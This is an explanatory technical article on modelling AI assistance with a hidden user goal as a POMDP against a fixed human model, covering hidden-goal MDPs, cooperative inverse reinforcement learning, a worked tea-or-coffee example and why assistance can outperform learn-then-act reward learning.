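# Assistance as a POMDP against a fixed model of human behavior

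## What problem does an assistant face when it does not know the user's goal?

In an assistance problem, a system acts alongside a person to help with a goal that the system cannot observe. Suppose a person walks into a kitchen wanting either tea or coffee. A household assistant can see the room and the person's movements, but not which drink the person wants. It can fill the kettle, set out a cup, or fetch the tea tin or the coffee jar. If it waits until the person is holding the coffee jar, it has little left to do, but if it acts at once, it may fetch the wrong thing, which the person then has to put away.

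Computer scientists have worked on this problem since the mid-2000s, in settings from meal preparation to file folders on a desktop. Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, describe some of the assistant's strategies. It can ask the person, although people and computers often lack a common language. It can help with the most likely goal. It can also do something that serves many goals, such as boiling water here, since both drinks need it. To choose among these, a designer needs a way to work out the value of each action while the drink is still uncertain and the person is about to move again.

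### The kitchen as a decision problem

The standard tool for modeling a sequence of decisions is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Its *state* is everything about the world that matters for what can happen next, such as the kettle being empty, the tin being in the cupboard, and the person being at the sink. An *action* is something the decision-maker can do in a state, such as filling the kettle or waiting. Because an action can have more than one possible outcome, the MDP contains a probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$ of moving to each state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For example, reaching for the tin usually retrieves it but occasionally knocks it over. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how that state was reached.

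The *reward* is a number that measures how good each step was. In the kitchen, it might be a small penalty for every movement the person has to make and a bonus when the right drink is on the table. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it, otherwise wait". Solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

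An assistant that knew which drink the person wanted would face an ordinary MDP. The person would respond to its actions with certain probabilities, and it could plan around those responses. With two possible drinks there are two such MDPs, both set in the same kitchen. Each morning the assistant is in one of them but cannot see which.

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, models decisions of this kind. It has the states, actions and rewards of an MDP, but the decision-maker cannot see the state directly. Instead, it receives observations, which are partial clues whose probabilities depend on the state. *Active Goal Recognition* (2019), which treats inferring another agent's goal as a planning problem, notes that it usually helps to remember past observations, because together they give a better estimate of the hidden state than the latest one does. Suppose that on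 two mornings the kettle is full and the person is standing at the sink. The kitchens look the same, but on one morning the person first opened and closed the tea cupboard, and an assistant that remembers this should act differently.

In an assistance problem, usually only a small part of the state is hidden. *NOPA* (2023), on helpers for household tasks, splits the state into a world state that both parties see and a goal that the helper has to infer. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, use the same split, with goals such as the dish a person means to cook. They draw the goal at random at the start of each episode and keep it fixed throughout. For simplicity, they also assume that the assistant sees the whole world state. An assistant with a poor view of the kitchen would have to infer the state of the kitchen as well as the goal.

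The assistant keeps track of the hidden part through its *belief*, a probability for each possible goal given everything it has observed. Before the person has moved, the belief may reflect nothing more than habit, say that this person mostly drinks coffee. Each movement then changes it according to *Bayes' rule*. If the assistant holds belief $b(g)$ in goal $g$ and sees the person take action $a$ in state $s$, the new belief is

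$$b'(g) \;\propto\; b(g)\,\pi_H(a \mid s, g),$$

where $\pi_H(a \mid s, g)$ is the probability that a person with goal $g$ would do $a$ in that state. In words: multiply the old probability of each goal by how expected the movement would be under that goal, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. A step towards the tap barely changes anything, because tea drinkers and coffee drinkers both take it. A hand on the tea tin changes a lot.

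The second factor in that formula is an assumption about how people behave, and the assistant needs one to infer the user's goal. If it assumed that tea drinkers and coffee drinkers behave alike, watching the user would not help it work out which drink they want.

A designer can also treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. An early workshop version of the work by Fern and colleagues uses this view to explain that assistance is more than prediction because an action can reduce uncertainty, make progress towards the goal, or both. Asking "coffee?" changes only the belief, boiling water changes only the kitchen, and holding out the coffee jar changes both, since the person will take it or wave it away.

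### One reward, two players

So far the reward has belonged to the person. The designer wants an assistant whose objective is always that this person gets what they want, and whose estimate of what that is improves with experience. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains why the assistant should not instead learn the person's values and adopt them as its own. People's behaviour in the morning often conveys a desire for coffee, and an assistant that adopted this desire would want coffee for itself.

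The *assistance game* builds this in. It is a game in which two players, a human and an assistant, receive the same reward. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), a paper on assistants that help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, defines it compactly. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each player, and a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters, which specify the goal, such as tea or coffee in the kitchen or, in a programming task, the tests that the finished code should pass. At the start, a state and a goal $\theta$ are drawn at random, and only the human sees $\theta$. At every step both players act, the state changes, and both receive $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, where $a^H$ is the human's action and $a^R$ the assistant's. If having to walk back to the cupboard lowers the person's reward, it lowers the assistant's by the same amount.

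Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the shared reward gives the human an incentive to teach and the assistant an incentive to learn, without the designer having to write either into the objective. In their version, both players know the probability distribution from which the goal was drawn.

Authors differ on the order in which the human and the assistant act. Fern and colleagues have them take turns, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have them act at the same time at each step. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the assistant sees the human's action before it picks its own. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) reduces each round to one exchange, in which the human acts on a private preference and the assistant responds. These choices affect the calculations, but in every version only the human knows the goal.

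### Joint optimum or best response

How well a game goes depends on both policies. Write $\pi_H$ for the human's and $\pi_R$ for the assistant's, and let

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right]$$

be the total reward they can expect together over $T$ steps. A designer can do one of two things with this quantity.

One approach is to search over both policies together for the pair that maximizes $J$, called the *joint optimum*. In the kitchen, this pair might include a convention in which a person who wants coffee touches the jar on the way to the tap, which takes an extra step, and the assistant then does everything else. The convention helps only if both follow it, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the optimal pair as the best the two can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns the goal. There may also be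 several optimal pairs, since knocking on the counter could work as well as touching the jar, and the players then have to settle on the same one. The 2016 paper leaves that difficulty to later work.

The other is to write down a *human model*, a policy $\hat\pi_H$ that the designer assumes the person follows for each goal, and to search only over the assistant's side:

$$\pi_R^{*} \in \arg\max_{\pi_R} J(\hat\pi_H, \pi_R).$$

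Fixing a model of human behavior, $\hat\pi_H$, turns the assistance game into a POMDP in which the assistant is the only decision-maker. In a kitchen, the model might have the person head for the right container most of the time and wander otherwise, so the assistant can treat the person's movements as events with known probabilities. The optimal policy in this POMDP is a *best response* to $\hat\pi_H$. The roles can also be reversed, as in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), which holds the assistant's policy fixed and derives a POMDP for the human.

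Finding the best joint policy for the human and the assistant can lead to a POMDP, and so can computing the assistant's best response to a fixed model of the human. Finding the best joint policy for two players who see different things is a decentralised POMDP, and general methods for solving these need time that grows doubly exponentially. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game is easier, because the goal is the only thing one player knows and the other does not. The search for the best pair of policies reduces to a POMDP for one imaginary coordinator, who tells both players what to do. The coordinator does not know the goal either, so each instruction to the human has to cover every possible goal, such as "move left if you want tea and right if you want coffee". With five possible movements and two drinks, there are 25 such instructions at each step. With twenty drinks,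 there are $5^{20}$, about 95 trillion. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) looked for a way to avoid this exponential growth in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A designer who computes a best response does not have this problem, because the only actions to choose among are the assistant's own.

A fixed model of the person also fixes how the assistant should interpret their movements. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* stresses that the assistant's change of belief depends on the whole human policy, not just the movement it sees. A hand on the coffee jar is evidence for coffee only to the extent that a tea drinker would have kept away from it. While a designer is still searching for the best pair of human and assistant policies, the human policy can change, and each revision changes how the assistant should interpret every movement.

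The assistant's half of a jointly optimal pair of policies works well when the person follows the other half, but someone who has just walked in to make a drink has not studied the assistant's policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that computing the optimal pair is not the same as solving the game, because a real system must also handle coordination problems and uncertainty about what the other player will do. A best response to a fixed model of the person requires only that people behave roughly as modelled. The human policy in the 2014 paper "need not be optimal in any sense", so the designer can model a forgetful or clumsy person if that is who uses the kitchen.

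Fern and colleagues acknowledge that their framework spares the developer from hand-coding help for every scenario but requires a model of the task and the person, or some way to learn one. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they use a human policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. The modelled person therefore never tries to teach the assistant, for example by touching the jar as a hint, and never notices that it has already guessed coffee. Laidlaw and colleagues adopt this form for simplicity and add, citing the 2016 paper, that some optimal human policy has it. The corollary in that paper is weaker, since it lets the policies depend on the assistant's belief as well.

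### Where the names come from

The idea grew out of assistive technology. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Task Assistance for Persons with Dementia* (2005) models handwashing assistance as both an MDP and a POMDP. In a 2007 conference paper, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues at Oregon State University introduced a general model, the "assistant POMDP", in which the hidden state is the person's goal and the assistant minimises the cost of reaching it. Fern and Tadepalli renamed the model the *hidden-goal MDP* (HGMDP) in 2010. In one of their examples, a "doorman" opens doors for a person crossing a grid of rooms towards a destination the doorman does not know. A 2014 article by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, with the same title as the 2007 paper, brings together the theory and experiments.

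Hadfield-Menell and colleagues came to a similar model in 2016 while working on value alignment, the problem of giving a powerful machine the objective that people mean it to have. They started from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour by assuming that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. They turned it into a game in which the human can choose to be informative, and called this *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). Laidlaw and colleagues credit *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Shah and colleagues, with showing that finding a best response to a fixed human policy is equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, which they call an *assistance POMDP*. Fern and colleagues had used nearly the same term in 2007. *AssistanceZero* followed in 2025 with a building task that has more than $10^{400}$ possible goals, compared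 with fewer than twenty in earlier studies.

The terminology in these papers can be confusing. Fern and colleagues call the person "the agent", while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call the helper "the robot". Laidlaw and colleagues write that assistance games first appeared under the names "hidden-goal MDPs" and "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning" (CIRL), which could suggest that the two are the same. They do share their components, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that the hidden-goal MDP can be considered a special case of CIRL. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also say that the key difference is how the human is treated. Fern and colleagues make the human part of the environment, with a policy given in advance, while CIRL treats the human as an actor whose policy is part of the solution.

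"Solving" an assistance game is ambiguous for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the optimal pair of human and assistant policies. Laidlaw and colleagues use "solving" to mean fixing a human model and looking for the assistant's best response to it, the same approach Fern and colleagues took in 2007.

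## How does a fixed model of the human turn assistance into a POMDP?

The 2014 article by Fern and colleagues works through the reduction in its simplest case, with alternating turns and only the goal hidden.

### The parts of a hidden-goal MDP

Fern and colleagues define a hidden-goal MDP (HGMDP) as a tuple, a list of everything the designer has to specify:

$$\langle S, G, A, A', T, R, \pi, I_S, I_G \rangle.$$

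- $S$ is the set of world states, such as the positions of the kettle, the jars and the human.
- $G$ is a finite set of goals the human might have.
- $A$ contains the human's actions and $A'$ the assistant's. The two sets can differ. In the cooking game that Fern and colleagues built for their experiments, the assistant can fetch ingredients but cannot pour them into the bowl, because nobody can undo that. $A'$ usually includes a "noop", which means doing nothing this turn.
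- $T(s, g, a, s')$ is the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when either party takes action $a$ and the human's goal is $g$.
- $R(s, g, a)$ is the immediate reward for an action by either party, measured from the human's point of view.
- $\pi(a \mid s, g)$ is the human's policy.
- $I_S$ and $I_G$ are the probability distributions from which each episode draws its starting state and its goal.

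$T$ can depend on the goal, although Fern and colleagues expect that in many cases it will not. A kettle, for example, boils the same way for tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. Fern and colleagues allow the dependence because it gives the designer an easy way to model simple communication, in which the human's reply to a question changes part of the state and depends on what the human wants.

An HGMDP includes the human's policy $\pi$ as well as the behavior of kettles and cupboards. Two designers who agree about the kitchen but disagree about how tea drinkers move around in it define two different HGMDPs, and the best assistant for one may be a poor assistant for the other. We assume for now that $\pi$ is given, whether it comes from data or from an assumption about rational behavior.

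### Making the human part of the environment

The POMDP's state is the pair $(s, g)$ of world state and human goal, of which the assistant sees only $s$. In the doorman game, the human's position (49 squares) and the door that is currently open (five possibilities, including none) make 245 world states. With three possible goals (wood, food or gold), the POMDP has 735 states.

The assistant then takes an action $a'$ in state $s$, and the world moves to some state $\tilde s$ with probability $T(s, g, a', \tilde s)$. Now it is the human's turn. The model draws an action $a$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s, g)$, and the world moves again, to $s^{+}$, where the assistant makes its next decision. The assistant controls nothing between its own action and $s^{+}$, so the designer can combine both moves into one transition:

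$$P_g(s^{+} \mid s, a') = \sum_{\tilde s} T(s, g, a', \tilde s) \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)\, T(\tilde s, g, a, s^{+}).$$

The rewards combine in the same way. The assistant's action earns its own reward plus the average reward of the human action that follows:

$$r_g(s, a') = R(s, g, a') + \sum_{\tilde s} T(s, g, a', \tilde s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)\, R(\tilde s, g, a).$$

Suppose the assistant fetches the coffee jar for someone who wants tea, and the model predicts that this person will put the jar back. The reward $r_{\text{tea}}$ for fetching the jar then includes the penalty for returning it, even though the human puts it back.

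For any single goal $g$, the two formulas define the ordinary MDP that an assistant would face if it knew the goal. An assistant that does not know the goal has to rely on observing $\tilde s$, the human's action $a$ and the new state $s^{+}$ after each of its own actions. The human's action is like a noisy sensor reading in a POMDP for robot navigation, and $\pi$ describes the noise.

Any assistant policy earns the same expected reward in this POMDP as it does alongside a human who actually follows $\pi$, because every sequence of states and actions has the same probability and earns the same reward in both settings. The policy with the highest expected reward in the POMDP is therefore the best response to $\pi$.

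### Keeping track of the goal

The assistant sees the world change as well as the human act, so the full Bayes update for one round has a factor for each event:

$$P(g \mid O_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P(g \mid O_{t-1})\; T(s, g, a', \tilde s)\; \pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)\; T(\tilde s, g, a, s^{+}),$$

where $O_t$ is everything observed up to round $t$ and $Z$ is the rescaling factor. If the goal makes no difference to $T$, both $T$ factors are the same for every goal and cancel. What remains is the shorter update given earlier, $P(g \mid O_t) \propto P(g \mid O_{t-1})\, \pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)$, which Fern and colleagues use. The assistant's own action has dropped out, so boiling water can reveal the goal only indirectly, by leading the human to do something that a tea drinker and a coffee drinker would do with different probabilities.

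Sometimes the assistant sees only the results of the human's actions. It may notice that the jar has left the shelf without seeing who moved it or how. Fern and colleagues then replace $\pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)$ with a sum over the human's possible actions, $\sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s, g)\, T(\tilde s, a, s^{+})$. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) also gives an update based on observed changes of state, and it allows for people reaching the same goal in several ways. It gives each goal a "policy bank", a set of policies that all achieve the goal, and averages the probability of the observed action over the set with equal weights. If a person picks one route to the coffee and keeps to it, the exact posterior would instead shift weight towards the routes that fit the person's movements so far, so the hidden state would have to include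 the route as well as the goal.

This part of the problem is close to inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms can be seen as estimating the hidden state needed to best respond to a fixed human policy. The algorithms differ mainly in the policy they assume, for example that the human acts optimally or picks better actions more often.

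Because the belief $b$ contains everything the history reveals about the goal, the optimal value with $n$ rounds left depends only on $s$ and $b$. It satisfies a *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of a situation through the values of the situations that can follow it:

$$V_n(s, b) = \max_{a'} \sum_{g} b(g) \Big[ r_g(s, a') + \sum_{o} P_g(o \mid s, a')\, V_{n-1}(s^{+}, b_o) \Big], \qquad V_0 = 0.$$

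Here $o = (\tilde s, a, s^{+})$ is what the assistant might observe in the coming round, $P_g(o \mid s, a')$ is its probability under goal $g$, and $b_o$ is the belief after that observation. For each action, the assistant adds the immediate reward to the value of continuing and averages the sum over the goals it considers possible and the human's possible responses under each goal. It then takes the action with the highest average.

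The equation needs no separate term for information, because an action that reveals the goal leads to beliefs $b_o$ from which the assistant can expect a higher reward.

### A worked example: tea or coffee

In an example small enough to solve by hand, a human in a kitchen wants either tea or coffee, and the assistant starts with probability 0.5 for each. On every turn, the assistant can prepare a drink, ask, or wait. Preparing a drink ends the episode, with a reward of +1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one. Asking reveals the goal and has a reward of −0.3. Waiting has a reward of −0.1 and lets the assistant watch the human take one more step. In the model of the human, each step goes to the cupboard of the wanted drink with probability 0.8 and to the other cupboard with probability 0.2, regardless of earlier steps. There is no time limit and no discounting.

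The belief update is easiest to follow in odds. A step towards the tea cupboard is four times as likely from a tea drinker as from a coffee drinker (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of tea by four. A step towards the coffee cupboard divides them by four. From even odds, one step towards tea gives 4 to 1, which is a belief of 0.8. A second gives 16 to 1, or 0.941, and a third gives 64 to 1, or 0.985. The problem is symmetric, so only the probability $p$ of the more likely drink matters.

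Two of the three options are easy to value. Preparing the likelier drink is worth $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average. Asking is worth $1 - 0.3 = 0.7$ whatever the assistant believes, because it is then certain to prepare the right drink.

The value of waiting is harder to compute because it depends on what the assistant does next. It is at most 0.9, though, since waiting subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the assistant can get at most 1 afterwards. At a belief of 0.985, preparing the drink has a value of 0.969, so the assistant should prepare it.

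At 0.941, preparing is worth 0.882. If the assistant waits instead, the next step confirms its guess with probability 13/17 and takes the belief to 0.985. Otherwise the belief falls to 0.8, where the value is certainly no more than 0.9. Even with that generous figure, waiting is worth at most

$$-0.1 + \tfrac{13}{17}(0.969) + \tfrac{4}{17}(0.9) = 0.853,$$

so the assistant should prepare the drink here as well.

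The values at 0.5 and 0.8 depend on each other, because a step can take the belief from either one to the other. At 0.8, the next step confirms the guess with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. If the assistant waits,

$$V(0.8) = -0.1 + 0.68 \times 0.882 + 0.32 \times V(0.5) = 0.5 + 0.32\, V(0.5).$$

Suppose the assistant also waits at 0.5. Any step takes it to 0.8 for one of the drinks, so $V(0.5) = V(0.8) - 0.1$. Solving the two equations gives 0.688 at 0.8 and 0.588 at 0.5. An assistant that only watches needs 2.94 steps on average to reach 0.941, and the cost of those steps adds up. Asking at 0.5 is worth 0.7, which is better. Putting 0.7 into the equation for 0.8 gives

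$$V(0.8) = 0.5 + 0.32 \times 0.7 = 0.724,$$

which beats asking (0.7) and preparing the drink (0.6). Waiting at 0.5 would now be worth $0.724 - 0.1 = 0.624$, which is still less than asking, so the solution is consistent.

| Belief in the likelier drink | Prepare it | Ask | Wait | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.624 | ask |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.724 | wait |
| 0.941 | 0.882 | 0.7 | 0.812 | prepare |

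If the assistant moves first with a belief of 0.5, it asks immediately and never reaches the other rows. Its belief is instead 0.8 if the human has already taken a step before the assistant's first turn, or if the assistant starts with a prior of 0.8 because this person usually drinks tea. In that case, it waits for one more step. With probability 0.68, the step confirms the guess and the assistant prepares the drink. With probability 0.32, the step contradicts the guess, the belief returns to 0.5, and the assistant asks.

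Waiting is best at $p = 0.8$ because asking carries three times the penalty and is often unnecessary. By the same calculation, the assistant should ask when $p$ is below about 0.76, wait when it is between about 0.76 and 0.89, and prepare the drink above that.

These thresholds depend on the human model, even when the kitchen and the rewards stay the same. If the human went to the right cupboard 95% of the time, a single step would raise the belief from 0.5 to 0.95. Watching one step and then preparing the drink would be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, so the assistant should watch before it considers asking. If the human chose a cupboard at random, whatever they wanted, watching would waste 0.1 per step. The assistant should then ask whenever $p$ is below 0.85 and otherwise prepare the more likely drink.

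### The general form

Shah and colleagues (2020) stated the construction for assistance games in general, so it does not depend on taking turns or on a fully visible kitchen. They start from a pair $\langle M, \pi^H \rangle$, an assistance game and one human policy. In their definition, which Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) restate in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, a solution is an assistant policy that maximizes expected discounted reward when the goal $\theta$ comes from the prior and the human follows $\pi^H$.

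If both players see the state and act at the same time, the hidden state is $(s, \theta)$, and the transitions and rewards are averages over the human's action:

$$T'(s', \theta \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R),$$

$$R'(s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

In a textbook POMDP, observations depend on the new state, so the designer has to include the human's latest action in the state for the assistant to observe it.

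The general definition also allows either player to see only part of the world, a case that *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* studies. The human's policy then depends on their history $h^H$, which is everything they have seen and done so far. A designer can still fix such a policy and build a POMDP, but the hidden state must include this history, so it becomes $(s, \theta, h^H)$. The assistant must estimate what the human has seen as well as what they want. For example, someone who heads for an empty cupboard may want coffee and not know that the jar has moved.

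For some human policies, the POMDP becomes much simpler. Turner and colleagues study a human who does nothing until some random moment and then reveals the entire reward function. Their examples include a restaurant that prepares before its customers have ordered. Until the order arrives, the assistant learns nothing about the goal, so its belief stays at the prior and only the visible state changes. They prove that if the human reveals the goal with the same probability $p$ at every step, the assistant can find its best policy for the period before that by solving an ordinary MDP. The reward for being in state $s$ in that MDP is

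$$(1 - p)\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[R_\theta(s)\big] + p\, \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[V^{*}_\theta(s)\big],$$

and the discount factor is $(1-p)\gamma$. The first term is the average reward of the state over all possible goals. The second measures how well the assistant could do from that state once it knows the goal, again averaged over goals. The restaurant should therefore prepare ingredients that keep many dishes possible, and the more so the sooner it expects the order.

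### What a fixed policy allows and what it excludes

A POMDP's transition probabilities must stay the same across all the assistant policies being compared. The human model therefore has to give the probability of each human action, for every goal and every possible history, before the search for an assistant policy begins. The modeled human can still respond to the assistant, because these probabilities can depend on the assistant's past actions.

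The human can react to what the assistant does because the state reflects the assistant's actions. In the doorman game, the state includes the open door, so the modeled human can walk through it if it leads the right way. Fern and colleagues also applied their model to a program that recommends folders to a computer user. There, the state contains the current folder and the three recommended ones, and the simulated user takes a recommendation if it shortens the path to the right folder and otherwise navigates there by the best route. In the tea example, the human answers a question because the state records that the assistant has asked one.

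The human can also have a memory, as long as the memory is part of the state. The state in the cooking game includes the actions taken so far, so the model can track the order of steps in a recipe. The model can also include forgetting. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) model a person whose memories of past observations become corrupted over time and who acts sensibly on the resulting false beliefs. For example, the person might look for their phone in odd places because they misremember where they left it. An observer has to infer both how quickly this person forgets and what they currently remember.

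This makes the hidden state much larger. Memories can change after the event, so the observer has to consider whole sequences of possible memories, and the computation needed for exact inference grows faster than exponentially with the length of the episode. Zhu and colleagues approximate exact inference by tracking a limited sample of possible people and memories. In simulated navigation tasks, their method needs fewer than 100 steps to infer how forgetful the person is. They also use it to build an assistant that chooses between reminding the person of something and telling them what to do. The method assumes that the observer already knows the general form of the memory process and how the environment works.

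A fixed human can still try to inform the assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* describes a chain of imagined players. The first human acts as if alone, and an imagined assistant interprets actions on that assumption. A second human anticipates those interpretations and chooses actions accordingly. The real assistant then uses the second human as its model. This human is teaching the imagined assistant, which the designer specified in advance, so the human's action probabilities do not change when the designer revises the real assistant.

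A fixed policy cannot represent a human whose behavior depends on the assistant's actual policy. Suppose someone touches the coffee jar as a hint, but only if the assistant would respond by making coffee. Compare two assistants that have both waited so far this morning, one that would make coffee after a touch and one that would ignore it. The state, the goal and the history are the same in both cases, but the human touches the jar only with the first assistant. No function of the state, the goal and the history can produce both behaviors. The designer would therefore need to know the assistant's policy to write down the transition probabilities, which are themselves needed to compute that policy.

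A fixed model of the human can cover a person who gradually learns the assistant's habits by watching it, because their behavior depends on what they have seen, and the designer can add that to the state. It doesn't cover a person who knows the assistant's policy in advance, from reading the manual or agreeing on signals with the assistant.

Fern and colleagues make the human simpler than the reduction requires. Their 2014 model rests on four assumptions:

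- The human has no memory. They call this assumption "not fundamental" and cite their earlier work on people whose goals break down into subgoals.
- The human is oblivious of the assistant's presence and of what it believes. The human can walk through an open door but does not wonder why it is open. Relaxing this without making the problem intractable is, in their view, an interesting direction for future work.
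- The human and the assistant alternate, with one action each per turn. They chose this for simplicity, and in their cooking game the assistant can take several actions in a row before it passes the turn back with a noop. Actions at the same moment remain outside their model, though they argue that many tasks that seem to need them divide into separate sequential threads.
- The assistant knows the set of possible goals from the start.

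Experiments by Fern and colleagues are relevant to the first two assumptions. When twelve computer science graduate students played the games, some kept to a fixed path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. A policy that depends only on the state and the goal can describe either kind of player, but the two kinds need different policies, so a single $\pi$ for everyone would be inaccurate for some of them. Fern and colleagues keep the policy fixed within each episode and update their estimate of it afterward, so the assistant solves a slightly different HGMDP in the next episode.

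Fern and colleagues consider the fourth assumption the hardest to relax. An assistant can learn how people behave by watching them, but it never sees a goal directly, so it is unclear how it could discover one that the designer left out. Under Bayes' rule, a goal with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the human does. In the folder experiment, Fern and colleagues made all 226 folders possible destinations, so that the assistant could still help a user heading for a folder they had never opened.

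## What can this assistant do that one which learns the goal first and acts second cannot?

Solving the assistance POMDP produces one policy that both infers the goal and acts on it, in whatever order earns the most reward. Many systems that learn from people instead use *reward learning*, which splits the work into two stages. A designer first fits a reward function to human feedback, such as answers to questions or demonstrations of a task, and then computes a policy that maximizes this reward. In the kitchen, a reward-learning assistant would ask its questions and settle on tea or coffee before touching the kettle.

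*Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes an ambitious plan that people in AI alignment once considered, which was to infer a reward function for human values from a huge record of human behavior, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximize it. The post calls this a very naive sketch and presents assistance games as a response to some of its problems.

### Reward learning as a restricted kind of assistance

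In *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, Shah and colleagues proved that reward learning is itself an assistance problem with some of the assistant's freedom removed. They start from *active* reward learning. Here the designer specifies a set of questions, a model of how a human with each possible reward function would answer them, and the number of questions the assistant may ask. The assistant chooses its questions, sees the answers, and commits to a policy. This is equivalent to an assistance problem with two restrictions:

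- The problem is *communicative*, which means that the human's actions only convey information and leave the physical world unchanged.
- The problem has two phases. All the communication comes before the assistant's first physical action, and the human conveys nothing after that.

The translation works in both directions, so every problem of this restricted kind is also an active reward learning problem.

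An assistant that is free to mix learning and acting can still ask everything first and act afterward. Its best policy therefore earns at least as much expected reward as the best learn-first policy, provided both face the same human model. It earns more when the best plan mixes the two, and Shah and colleagues built small kitchen environments to show when that happens.

The assistant can start work before it knows the full goal. In one example, it has to bake a pie for a human who is busy elsewhere, and it does not know whether the human wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Every pie needs the same dough, so the assistant makes the dough and asks about the filling when the human becomes available. A learn-first system cannot follow this plan because it must learn the goal before it acts.

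Suppose an assistant must make a human tea or coffee without knowing which they want, and the human is out of the kitchen for the first two turns. Boiling water takes two turns, asking takes one, and making the drink takes one. The right drink gives a reward of 1. Each turn subtracts 0.1, and asking subtracts another 0.6 by phone or 0.1 in person. A learn-first assistant does best by waiting for the human, asking, boiling the water and making the drink, which takes six turns and gives a total reward of $1 - 0.6 - 0.1 = 0.3$. Phoning immediately would save two turns but give a total of 0. The unrestricted assistant boils the water while the human is out, asks when they return, and makes the drink, which takes four turns and gives 0.5. The 0.2 gain comes from using the two turns that the learn-first assistant spends waiting.

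The assistant can wait to ask a question until it knows the answer matters. In another kitchen the human wants apples, but the apples may have worms. If they do, the assistant has to put them in either the trash or the compost, and it doesn't know which the human prefers. It asks only if it finds worms. A learn-first assistant has to decide whether to ask before it has looked at an apple.

Suppose one batch of apples in ten has worms, asking a question lowers the reward by 0.2, and using the wrong bin lowers it by 1. An assistant that learns the goal first loses 0.2 every time if it asks. If it never asks and picks a bin at random, it loses $0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.05$ on average, so it should not ask, and half the people with wormy apples will find them in the wrong bin. An assistant that asks only after finding worms loses $0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$ on average and always uses the right bin.

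**Learning from ordinary actions.** In a third kitchen, the human is equally likely to want cake or pie, and the human and assistant can communicate only through physical actions. The assistant has to infer which dessert the human wants from what they do while making it. A communicative problem does not allow this, because moving ingredients changes the world as well as revealing a preference.

Reward learning can also use physical behavior, since a designer can record demonstrations and fit a reward function to them. But the human then has to do the whole task alone at least once, and the assistant can't help until the next time. In assistance, the human's first few movements are evidence of the goal and also part of the task, so the assistant can help with the rest.

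A robot can also infer what people want from how they have arranged a room. In *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah finds that a robot that simply optimizes the inferred reward has a "status quo bias". People have already shaped the room to their liking, so the inferred reward strongly favors leaving everything where it is. To fix this, he has the robot maximize a reward function that only the human knows. The robot then treats what it infers from the room as a prior belief, which it can revise through later interaction.

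### Helping toward several goals at once

Shah and colleagues use kitchens small enough to solve, with a simulated human. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017) tested a similar idea on real robots with real people in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*. In *shared autonomy*, a person and an automatic system work together toward the person's goal, for example by both steering one robot arm. Most earlier systems used what Javdani and colleagues call *predict-then-act*, in which the system predicts the person's goal and starts helping once its confidence passes a threshold.

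When several objects sit close together, a system that predicts the goal before acting may reach its confidence threshold too late. Javdani and colleagues had people steer a fork on a robot arm toward one of three bites of food. The predict-then-act system gave no help for 69% of the time and took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its threshold. The hard part of the task is turning the fork to point downward, which people had to do at the start and which is the same for every bite.

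The alternative is an assistance POMDP, in which the assistant chooses movements that are good on average over the goals. For each goal $g$, the designer computes $Q_g(x, u, a)$, the expected total cost if the arm is at $x$, the human pushes the joystick in direction $u$, the assistant adds the movement $a$, and the assistant then acts as well as possible for that goal. The assistant looks for the movement with the lowest average cost,

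$$Q(b, u, a) = \sum_g b(g)\, Q_g(x, u, a),$$

where $b(g)$ is its belief in goal $g$. This is not the exact solution of the POMDP. It is an approximation known as *hindsight optimization* or QMDP, which treats the goal as if it would become known one step later.

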